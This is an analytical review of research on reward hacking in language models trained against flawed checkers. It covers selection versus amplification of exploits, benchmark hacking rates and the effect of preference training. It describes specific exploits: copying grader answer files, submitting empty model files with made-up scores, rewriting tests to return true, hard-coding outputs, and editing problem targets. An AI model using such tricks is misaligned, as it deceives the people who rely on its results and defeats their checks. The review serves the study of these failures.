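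In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, say it will use "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". If so, it would come much closer than RLVR to the proposal's first condition. As evidence for the approach, they cite AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. They say that removing human games from training raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to over 5,000.

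That comparison exaggerates the effect, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network and the search. A better comparison is AlphaGo Master, which used nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. DeepMind rated it at 4,858, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Even so, human data was unnecessary in Go and may have been a slight handicap.

By contrast, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating human players. *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) shows that it did much worse without the human data. StarCraft II has hidden information and far more possible actions, and trial and error had trouble finding good strategies among them, even though the game reports exactly who won. Three of the researchers who joined Ineffable in 2026 had worked with Silver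 on AlphaStar.

Huang and Lin do not discuss safety, and neither does the announcement by Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that also invested in Ineffable. Silver has said more in "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 essay he wrote with Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue for moving beyond human data because in mathematics, coding and science it "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They also suggest that learning from experience could make agents safer. According to The Decoder's summary, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, agents could learn to notice the unintended consequences of their actions, users' feedback could improve the reward, and slow real-world processes such as medical studies would limit how fast anything could go wrong.

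Silver and Sutton's reward scheme, which Byrnes quotes at length, relies on human feedback. A user might ask an agent to "improve my fitness". A neural network would then turn measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's reported satisfaction would help adjust that network over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising user feedback at the top level and measurements from the world at the lower level. An agent trained this way would have an obvious incentive to learn what satisfies its users. It would start without human data but acquire human models through experience, so it would not be the kind of system that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

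Byrnes thinks the plan would fail because the measurements are partial checkers. An agent could raise a step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would reply that the user could complain and the reward would change. Byrnes agrees that developers have always handled exploits this way, by watching what an agent does, editing the reward and trying again. He expects this method to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Ofria's programs got around two versions of a test without foreseeing anything, though they had many generations to do it.

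Byrnes also raises a drawback of training without human text that Kumar and Garrabrant did not emphasise. He argues that a language model is fairly likely to be kind because pretraining makes it imitate people, most of whom care about others to some degree. An agent that learned only from rewards would not inherit this, and could learn how people behave without caring what happens to them. He concludes that such an agent would almost certainly be callous, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports, since nobody has built one with general abilities. But his basic point seems right. A developer who leaves out human text removes examples of how decent people act as well as information about how people can be fooled.

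In 2021 Shah expected that learning general reasoning from people would be much easier than discovering it through something like evolution. Results since then mostly support him. AlphaProof, which handles a wider range of mathematics than AlphaGeometry or Minimo, started from human text and proofs, and abstract data has so far worked only as a supplement to text. But the alternative has been tested much less, because most of the field's money and effort has gone into models trained on text, and Ineffable could still prove him wrong.

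Garrabrant replied at the time that developers would not have to rerun evolution, because they could build in what people already know about good reasoning without training a system on human behaviour. AlphaGeometry partly supports his claim, since its designers gave it rules of deduction instead of examples of human proofs. Geometry has a short list of such rules, and an engine that applies them can also check the result. A simulated world for learning science in general would need rewards for many goals that nobody can define so precisely. Its designers would have the same problem as Sims, who wanted his creatures to walk but had only a program that measured how fast they moved.

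## Does training on a flawed checker create reward hacking or select habits already present?

Training on a flawed checker mostly amplifies exploits that a model already tries occasionally, but the size of the effect varies widely. In one study, wrong answers kept the same share of the rewards for 800 steps, while in another, hacking rose from almost nothing to over 96% of answers.

Evolved programs and game-playing agents had to find their exploits by chance, but a language model starts with many habits from human text, so some of its hacks may predate its training on the checker. Selection, in the strict sense, means that honest passes and false positives keep their original ratio on each question, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Creation means that training produces an exploit the starting model never used. In amplification, which lies between the two, a rare exploit increases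 relative to honest answers until it is common.

It is hard to show that training created a hack rather than selected one already present, because a reward can only reinforce answers the model has produced. Suppose the model gives eight answers to each of 32 problems in every training step. A hack that appears once in a thousand answers would occur in about 23% of steps, but a test of 300 answers before training would probably miss it.

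Researchers also cannot measure hacking from the training record alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing two cases with the same model and checker, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. The checker returns the same verdicts in both cases, so even complete logs look the same. To detect any hacking, researchers need an experiment that compares the flawed checker with a stricter one.

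### Wrong programs that predate the training

The best evidence for selection comes from ordinary unit tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 Python problems from MBPP, using either the few original tests or a much larger generated set. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each set and no drift penalty. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main questions and thresholds before collecting the data.

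On 292 problems kept out of training, the models trained on the larger test set had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for considering the weak tests harmless. But training improved the model by less than 3 points with either set of tests, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce.

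The weak tests did reward wrong programs. They accepted 2,821 answers that failed the extra tests, and Zhang audited all of them because generated tests can be faulty too. Zhang found real bugs in 47.57%. Most of the others failed because the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem did not allow, expected a different convention or ran out of time. The true share with real bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 61%, because the errors cluster on certain problems. Zhang first estimated 69%, then lowered the figure after finding more reasons to excuse answers during the audit.

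The share of rewarded answers that were false positives barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang also sampled three models before any reinforcement learning and looked at 11 wrong outputs that kept earning rewards. Nine were at least as common among these models' false positives as among the trained models'. Zhang calls the first group untrained, but they had already been pretrained and taught to follow instructions. Sixteen answers per problem, sampled in advance, predicted fairly well where the false rewards would occur, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

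Two other small models gave similar results, with real bugs making up 45% and 63% of their false positives. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and found no growth in any of 12 runs. The evidence is weak for one of the models, because the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time.

These results closely match strict selection, but they concern a mild kind of hack. The wrong programs look like honest attempts to solve the problem. The most frequently rewarded error came from 55 distinct programs, so the model had not settled on a trick, and a search for deliberate tampering found none. Zhang's experiment shows that training does not always amplify ordinary mistakes, but it does not show what happens when a model can stop trying to solve the problem.

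### Exploits that spread during training

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles that a model can pass without solving them. The model reads descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and must find a rule that explains their directions. Suppose train 0 has a red car and heads east, while train 1 has a blue car and heads west. A good answer is that a train heads east if it has a red car. But the model can also write "train 0 heads east, train 1 heads west", which only restates the directions. A checker that only compares the answer with the known directions accepts both.

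Helff and colleagues tell them apart using what they call isomorphic testing. They rename the objects, so that train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but keep properties such as colour. The rule about red cars still gives the right directions, but the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones.

The shortcut uses no knowledge of people. The model copies names from the puzzle, and the checker has no human preferences or human blind spots for the model to learn about.

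The researchers then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which had already learned from demonstrations and preference comparisons. One copy earned its reward from the checker that compares directions, and the other from the checker that renames the objects. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored roughly the same on both checks. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a full reward of 10, while the second copy never developed a gap.

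The two runs differed only in the checker, so the flaw probably caused the shortcut to spread. Chance differences between two single runs could also explain it, but that seems unlikely for a gap this large. The experiment doesn't show that training created the shortcut. Nearly equal scores at the start mean that lists were rare, but the model may still have written one occasionally.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of existing models from 2025 or earlier.

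| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
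| OLMo 3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | No | 0 | 2% to 7% |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | Presumably not | 0 | 0% to 14% |

All the shortcuts came from models that had gone through RLVR, or presumably had. This is suggestive, but OpenAI does not publish enough about its training to confirm which of its models did, and two of the three OLMo models went through RLVR without using the shortcut. The Ministral models had fewer chances to use it, because only about half of their answers were valid logic programs. The two 32-billion-parameter OLMo models offer a better comparison. Version 3.1 had the same setup with longer reinforcement learning, and it produced 13 shortcuts, while the earlier version produced none.

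Shortcut use depends on reasoning effort as well as training. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low effort and 83 at high effort (84 in the paper's text). More than 90% of shortcuts appeared in the harder half of the puzzles. Helff and colleagues think models fall back on a list when they cannot find the rule, and that extra thinking time helps them discover this option.

In some answers, the model phrased the list as a rule, for example by saying that a train heads east if it has this car, or that car, and so on through every eastbound train. The researchers suspect that training had taught the model to conceal what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle requires a rule, so a model that has only a list may write the list in the form of one.

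Reinforcement learning alone led to hacking less often in Countdown-Code, where the model can edit the files that define its arithmetic problem and check its answer. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models this way, and only two, both from the Qwen2.5 family, learned to hack, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

One of the two models, with 3 billion parameters, ended up hacking about 60% of problems. In one example, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tried three sums, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and chose the sum it judged closest to 57, which came to 175. It then changed the target in the file to 175. This looks more like handing in the best answer available than like a plan to defeat the test. That habit is common in human writing, and the test happened to reward it here.

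### Padding an explanation

In the logic puzzles and in Countdown-Code, the exploit is a distinct alternative to solving the problem. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a model can also reach an exploit gradually. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of security policies. Each policy uses ten features, such as the user's role, which have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered in each case. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and penalises it for citing others.

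The model started at 0.731. After 150 training steps with the exact checker, it reached 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871. Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated this with seven kinds of flawed checker. The losses below are relative to that average, and paired figures come from two separate runs.

| Flawed checker | True score after training | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
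| Asks only whether the cited reasons are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 0.204, 0.232 | Hacked by padding |
| Asks only whether the relevant reasons appear | 0.692 | 0.179 | Hacked by padding |
| Checks only that the decision is stated correctly | 0.714 | 0.158 | Almost no learning signal |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0.051 | Weaker learning |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.193, 0.223 | Score fell below its starting level |
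| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | 0.230 | Score fell below its starting level |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.027, 0.065 | Little harm |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.875, 0.840 | −0.003, 0.031 | Little harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 0.006 | Little harm |

A large loss can happen without reward hacking. The checker that scored only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps had no score differences to learn from. The model drifted without exploiting anything.

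The padding exploited the checker that tested whether the reasons were enough. Citing every feature guarantees that the explanation includes enough of them, while citing only the few that matter risks leaving one out. Under that checker, the average number of features cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three had decided the case. Under the exact checker, the average fell below four.

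This experiment comes closest to showing that training can create reward hacking. The starting model already cited more features than it needed, and training first favoured its longer lists. That made still longer lists more likely, which training could then favour. Repeated selection of small variations produced longer lists than the model usually wrote at the start, much as breeders can produce a dog smaller than any of its ancestors. The model kept the habit on real security policies it had never seen, where it cited almost every relevant feature and many irrelevant ones.

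The evidence that padding lowers the true score is stronger than the evidence for how much it does. When the researchers rebuilt the experiment in different software, padding lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, but by only 0.017 to 0.096. They could not explain why the original losses were so much larger.

### Demonstrations that contain hacks

Khalifa and colleagues used the six models that had resisted hacking in Countdown-Code to examine what earlier training contributes. They collected about 16,000 worked solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Developers often filter demonstrations this way. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, so about 1.2% of the demonstrations, or roughly 190, were hacks.

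Fine-tuning on this data left the models' hacking rates near zero. Reinforcement learning then raised them quickly, in some cases within 100 steps. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, neither of which had hacked before, reached hacking rates above 96% in the final evaluation. When the researchers removed the hacks from the demonstrations and repeated the same reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, it barely hacked and solved about 78% of the problems. A few bad examples therefore accounted for almost all of the hacking, although tests of the fine-tuned model's ordinary behaviour would have raised little concern.

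The demonstrations also seem to have shaped the form of the hack. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always rewrote the test to return "true", as o4-mini had done. The 3-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead of the test. The models differ in size, so the demonstrations may not be the only reason for the difference, but it is what we would expect if training amplifies whichever exploit a model already has.

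In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Three small models all began hacking later with 5% hacks than with 10% or 20%. Two of them also levelled off at a lower rate of hacking, while the third reached about 80% whatever the share of hacks. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked, even though the original demonstrations it was given included hacks.

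Strict selection cannot explain all of this, because it would not have made right answers rarer. In the two Qwen models that hacked most, honest performance fell as hacking took over, so the exploit displaced a skill the models already had.

The reward hacking also spread to other tasks. The researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model programming problems from HumanEval and showed it up to three of the tests. A monitoring model classified 3% of its passing solutions as hacks before this training and 38% afterwards. Most of these hacks copied expected values from the tests instead of rewriting the test file, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards. The prompts may have encouraged the hacking, since they included a statement that the model would earn a reward only if the test passed. A model that had learned to take that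 statement literally would behave the same way.

A model may also need some skill before it can exploit a checker. Arunkumar and colleagues found that padding lowered the true score of a weak version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini by only 0.017 points, which was within the noise. When they gave the model a better start, which raised its score with the exact checker from 0.672 to 0.764, padding lowered its true score by 0.087.

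### Why the experiments disagree

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for when hacks gain on honest answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that the checker accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, let *s* with the subscript G, H or N be the change to the model's parameters that most increases the log-probability of that kind of answer. If training follows the reward in very small steps, without a drift penalty, and the checker accepts every right answer, then

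$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

The last term is never negative and grows with *q*, so it adds more to the growth of hacks when they are already common. The other term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers, and negative if those changes favour correct answers over hacks.

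If hacks and correct answers respond to the same changes, then *s*_H equals *s*_G, both terms are zero, and the hacks' share doesn't change. That may be what happened in Zhang's experiment, where buggy and correct programs probably came from similar coding habits. Listing trains and rewriting a test are unlike solving the problem, so training can favour them separately from correct solutions. Nobody has measured these quantities in the language models concerned, so this is only a plausible reading.

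Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that another difference is how many problems an exploit works on. They trained a network with about 100,000 parameters from scratch, without human text, to answer 64 multiplication questions. For each question, their checker accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

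Suppose the checker accepts 97 as the answer to only one of 64 questions. It penalises 97 whenever the network gives it on the other 63. Because the network uses the same parameters for every question, those penalties also make 97 less likely on the one question where it would pass. If the checker accepts 97 on every question, it never penalises the network for giving that answer.

With GRPO, hacks started at about 13% of rewarded answers. That share fell by 10 percentage points on average when each wrong answer earned reward on only one question, and rose by 66 points when the same wrong answer earned reward on all 64. In a version of the experiment with exact updates instead of sampled ones, the number of questions sharing an answer no longer mattered once the researchers gave each question its own copy of the network. Training step size also had an effect, and in some runs with large steps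 even the single-question hacks grew.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that this is why Zhang's results differ from Khalifa's. Each of Zhang's wrong programs passes the tests for its own problem and would fail on most others, while rewriting the test file works on every problem in Countdown-Code. The idea extends to the other two studies, because a model can list the trains in any puzzle and pad any explanation. It also fits Egashira and colleagues' conclusion that the type of error matters more than the overall error rate.

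The length of training probably matters too. Use of the shortcut in the train puzzles rose sharply only around step 250, and the larger OLMo model used it only after extended training. Zhang's runs covered that range without any growth in its use, but with smaller models and easier problems.

A model's size alone explains little about whether it hacks. Khalifa's worst-affected models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, yet a model with 3 billion learned to hack without demonstrations and a Llama model with 8 billion never did. GPT-5 used far fewer shortcuts than smaller related models. The difficulty of the problems for a particular model seems more relevant, since both o4-mini and the models given the train puzzles tended to cheat when they could not find an honest solution.

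Of these explanations, the type of exploit accounts for the most, but this remains a guess because the experiments differ in so many ways. Researchers could test it by training one model on problems with two planted flaws, one that works on every problem and one specific to each problem. They would also need to sample the starting model many thousands of times to learn how often it used each exploit before training.

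### Starting without human text

If training mostly selects habits already present, a system that had never seen human text would lack the habits language models start with, such as hard-coding a value or submitting a nearly correct answer, but it would have others. The result of selection depends on how common exploits are compared with honest solutions, and a system that starts with random programs produces very few honest solutions to hard problems. GenProg, for example, mostly passed its tests by deleting code.

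Pretraining on human text may prevent some reward hacking. Six of the eight models in Countdown-Code improved at arithmetic even though the test was easy to cheat, presumably because pretraining had already made honest solutions common enough to earn rewards. A model without that pretraining might have learned to edit the test first.

If training mostly amplifies existing habits, the checker and the way a network shares its parameters matter more than where those habits came from. Li's experiment shows that a wrong answer can spread in a network never trained on human text. But the researchers had planted that answer in earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show that such a system would find an exploit on its own. The evolved programs and game-playing agents provide that evidence, since they discovered their exploits without help.

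A system trained without human text would not have o4-mini's hacks to imitate. It could still learn from its own bad examples, because some of these systems train on their earlier successes. Minimo trains on proofs it has found, and its exact proof checker keeps out false ones. If the checker were flawed, the system's own hacks would enter its training data, as o4-mini's did.

No experiment has yet trained a system from scratch, with no human text and no planted exploit, against a checker like the one in the train puzzles. The puzzles would suit such an experiment well because a system can state its rules in formal logic without learning a human language. Researchers could also rename the trains to detect when the system began listing them individually instead of stating a general rule.

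## Do models trained mainly on checkers hack more than models also trained on human preferences?

In the closest available comparison, a DeepSeek model trained only on checkers after pretraining hacked 13.9% of the time, while a related model also trained on demonstrations and preferences hacked 0.6% of the time. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to preference training. Hacking rates have since varied by far more than this between successive releases from a single developer, even though all of those models were presumably trained on both checkers and preferences.

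The DeepSeek figures come from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Unlike the training experiments with planted flaws, a benchmark like this cannot show when a model learned a behavior, but it can include much larger models.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Each model works on an isolated computer without internet access, where it can run commands, write Python and edit files. It has 15 minutes to do a task from one of four families: cleaning data and training a small prediction model, tracing a fault through server logs, making a program faster, or rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which the model does separately or in chains. Every task can be solved honestly, and the prompt doesn't mention cheating.

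A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the answers. Separately, a program searches the record of each run for six kinds of exploit.

| Exploit | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from a nearby file that is not part of the task |
| Tampering | Edits the grading code, its settings or a protected file |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips a required step and forges its output |
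| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow format check, or improves a stand-in for the real goal |
| Special-casing | Hard-codes answers to the checks it can see |
| Denial of evaluation | Tries to crash the grader or make it time out |

One task requires searching a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain requests, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found a file containing the grader's answers, and copied them in two calls. Another task required R1-Zero to train and evaluate a prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty model file along with made-up scores.

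The second case is plainly reward hacking, but the first is more debatable because nobody had told o3 to leave the file alone. Models that show their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, and in Thaman's examples the model usually presents the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
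| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The harder variants have more data, tighter limits and more decoys, but the same opportunities to cheat. A typical honest solution takes 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. Every model hacked more on the harder variants, including the two that had not hacked on the standard tasks. Chance could explain the rise in those two, but not a rise in all 13 models. Similarly, hacking jumps when a chain reaches its fifth step, the first that the model cannot check for itself.

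Thaman also tried closing the loopholes by moving the grader's files out of reach, enforcing strict formats, randomising intermediate outputs and verifying each step. Together these measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The best single measure, stricter boundaries around the grader, cut it only to 3.8%. Models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, against 83.2%), so most of the exploits were probably unnecessary. However, the models themselves had not changed, so the drop is evidence about the effect of opportunity on hacking, not of training.

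### The DeepSeek siblings

The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. These are consistent with about 275 scored attempts per model, with roughly two exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Thaman adds that the gap appears in all four task families, but this is weaker support than it seems. The paper reports a rate above zero for V3 in every family, which would require at least four exploits rather than two.

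Both models started from the same base. Thaman calls V3's later training "SFT-focused", meaning that it was mainly supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and says that the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 had checker training too, which makes the contrast even less clear. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples and then used GRPO, with checkers wherever a rule could decide the answer and a reward model elsewhere. V3 also learned from an internal R1 model's outputs, which DeepSeek had filtered for quality.

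All of V3's post-training took about 5,000 GPU hours, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports 101,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. R1-Zero therefore had roughly 20 times as much training on checkers, or more. It also had no demonstrations or preference training. Any of these differences could account for the hacking. The V3 report describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but R1-Zero's empty model file makes that hard to accept as a general claim.

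The full R1 would be a more useful comparison, because DeepSeek trained it on checkers, demonstrations and preferences. Thaman did not test it, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) did. The paper built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wants. In one, a model working in sales can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, the file describing one of the model's tasks is empty, and the model can pass by making up an answer.

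Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after training for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, with relative increases ranging from 32% to 170%. R1 did so 56% more often than V3. The smallest increase was in a pair of OLMo models, where the later stage of training included preference comparisons as well as reinforcement learning. So preference training does not reliably cancel the effect of training on checkers, at least in the amounts these developers used. It might still reduce the effect, but we can't tell because the study did not include R1-Zero.

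Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they could cheat. The increase was much larger in coding settings (301% on average) than elsewhere (43%), possibly because coding problems made up much of the training.

OpenAI's reasoning models hacked Thaman's tasks 7 to 13 times as often as GPT-4o, which fits the pattern in Helff and colleagues' logic puzzles. But o3 was very likely trained on human preferences too, and it hacked about as often as R1-Zero.

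The Claude models are the strongest evidence that checker training doesn't have to lead to frequent hacking. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning, but Thaman classes them separately because it was only one part of a broader process. That classification relies on guesses about what companies do in private. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked 3.9% of the time, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed its tendency to special-case tests partly to training that had rewarded it. Anthropic reduced the rate to zero on these tasks within a few releases, probably without giving up checkers. It may have used preferences, better checkers, or methods for catching hacks during training, but the benchmark results aren't enough to determine which.

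### Impossible tests and long projects

Hacking rates near zero also depend on models having a reasonable honest option. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed that option in *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing programming problems to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. They told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

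OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short contest problems with one wrong value. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the software tasks with contradictory tests, mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more inventive methods. Some returned an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with, and others counted how many times the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly.

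How often models cheated depended heavily on the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% when told to stop and explain any flaw it found. The loosest prompt also asked the model to "pass all tests", which conflicted with its other instructions, so some of what the benchmark counts as cheating may be a poor guess about which instruction mattered more. On the software tasks, letting the model flag the problem for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

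Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked at larger projects, 30 in all, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agent sees tests for individual features. Hidden tests then combine those features in ways the written specification already requires. The measure of hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

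Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. The gap was wider for weaker models and bigger projects. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

When the researchers read the programs behind these numbers, they found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built each feature of a database separately, and the features failed when a query used several at once. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Like Zhang's buggy programs, it seems to be an honest attempt. The numbers therefore do not mean that Opus 4.6 cheats on almost half of its work.

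The clearest deliberate exploit came from OpenAI's Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer search program kept the version with the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Selecting on a flawed score was enough to favor the exploit, without any update to the model.

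### Newer models

An early account, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described models that exploited bugs in scoring code although they disavowed such strategies when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that in one of METR's tests, a model hacked in 80% of attempts, and still did so in 80% after researchers asked it not to cheat.

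Instructions not to hack now work better, at least on some tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the solution and the grader's tests to each of 89 programming tasks, and logged every time an agent opened the files. Without a warning, five recent models opened them in 23% to 48% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended shortcuts lowered the rate to between 12% and 25% for four of the models, but the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 48% to 60%. When the prompt told the models not to open solutions or tests, the rates fell to between 0% and 7%.

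The figures from runs without a warning probably overstate bad intent, because a note in the folder described the folder's contents but did not forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them.

The same researchers ran four of these models on two other benchmarks, both for coding. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), a study of text games, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened a hidden solution in under 2% of trials but exploited a planted bug in 36%. It makes little sense, then, to rank models by a single hacking rate, and Thaman's ranking might change with other kinds of exploit.

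The most recent figures come from an audit by the company Scale AI, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026). The audit checked 3,810 runs that had passed their benchmarks to see whether the agent had deliberately exploited the test. It counted a task as hacked if any passing attempt at it did so. The results below are for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems.

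| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the violations involved finding the published fix in the project's version history. Other evaluators found high rates of hacking around the same time. Rogero cites METR's finding that Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Rogero also cites METR's June 2026 report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model.

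The sharp fall afterwards is encouraging but hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues did not hold the setup constant, so some of the later models may simply have had less access to the version history or the internet. The figures also count only passing runs, so they leave out agents that try to cheat and fail. That omission does not explain most of Anthropic's drop, since Fable 5 hacked 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. But the rate did not fall on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where it was slightly higher for Fable 5.1 (3.0%) than for Fable 5 (1.5%).

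Even if only half of the change on SWE-Bench Pro is real, it is larger than the gap between V3 and R1-Zero. All six models were presumably trained on both checkers and human preferences, so OpenAI's rate probably rose from 2% to 68% and then fell to zero because of how developers trained the models or set up the tests, not because of whether they used human preferences.

### Restraint or concealment

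R1-Zero is still a difficult case for the proposal to train AI without human models, because it had the least human input after pretraining and hacked the most. Demonstrations and preferences may train a model to do what the person setting the task meant, even when a program decides whether it passes. The effect of warnings supports this, since asking a model to avoid unintended shortcuts helps only if the model can work out what the person intended and tends to act on it.

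A system built as Kumar and Garrabrant proposed would lack the knowledge of what people consider cheating, as well as the disposition to avoid it. It could obey a precise rule, such as a ban on opening a certain folder, but it would not understand a general request not to cheat. Its developers would have to rely entirely on the checker and the sandbox.

R1-Zero falls between the two options that Kumar and Garrabrant thought defensible, which were modelling people very well and not modelling them at all. Its record is a warning about removing human feedback from a model already trained on web text, but it is weaker evidence about a model that was never trained on such text.

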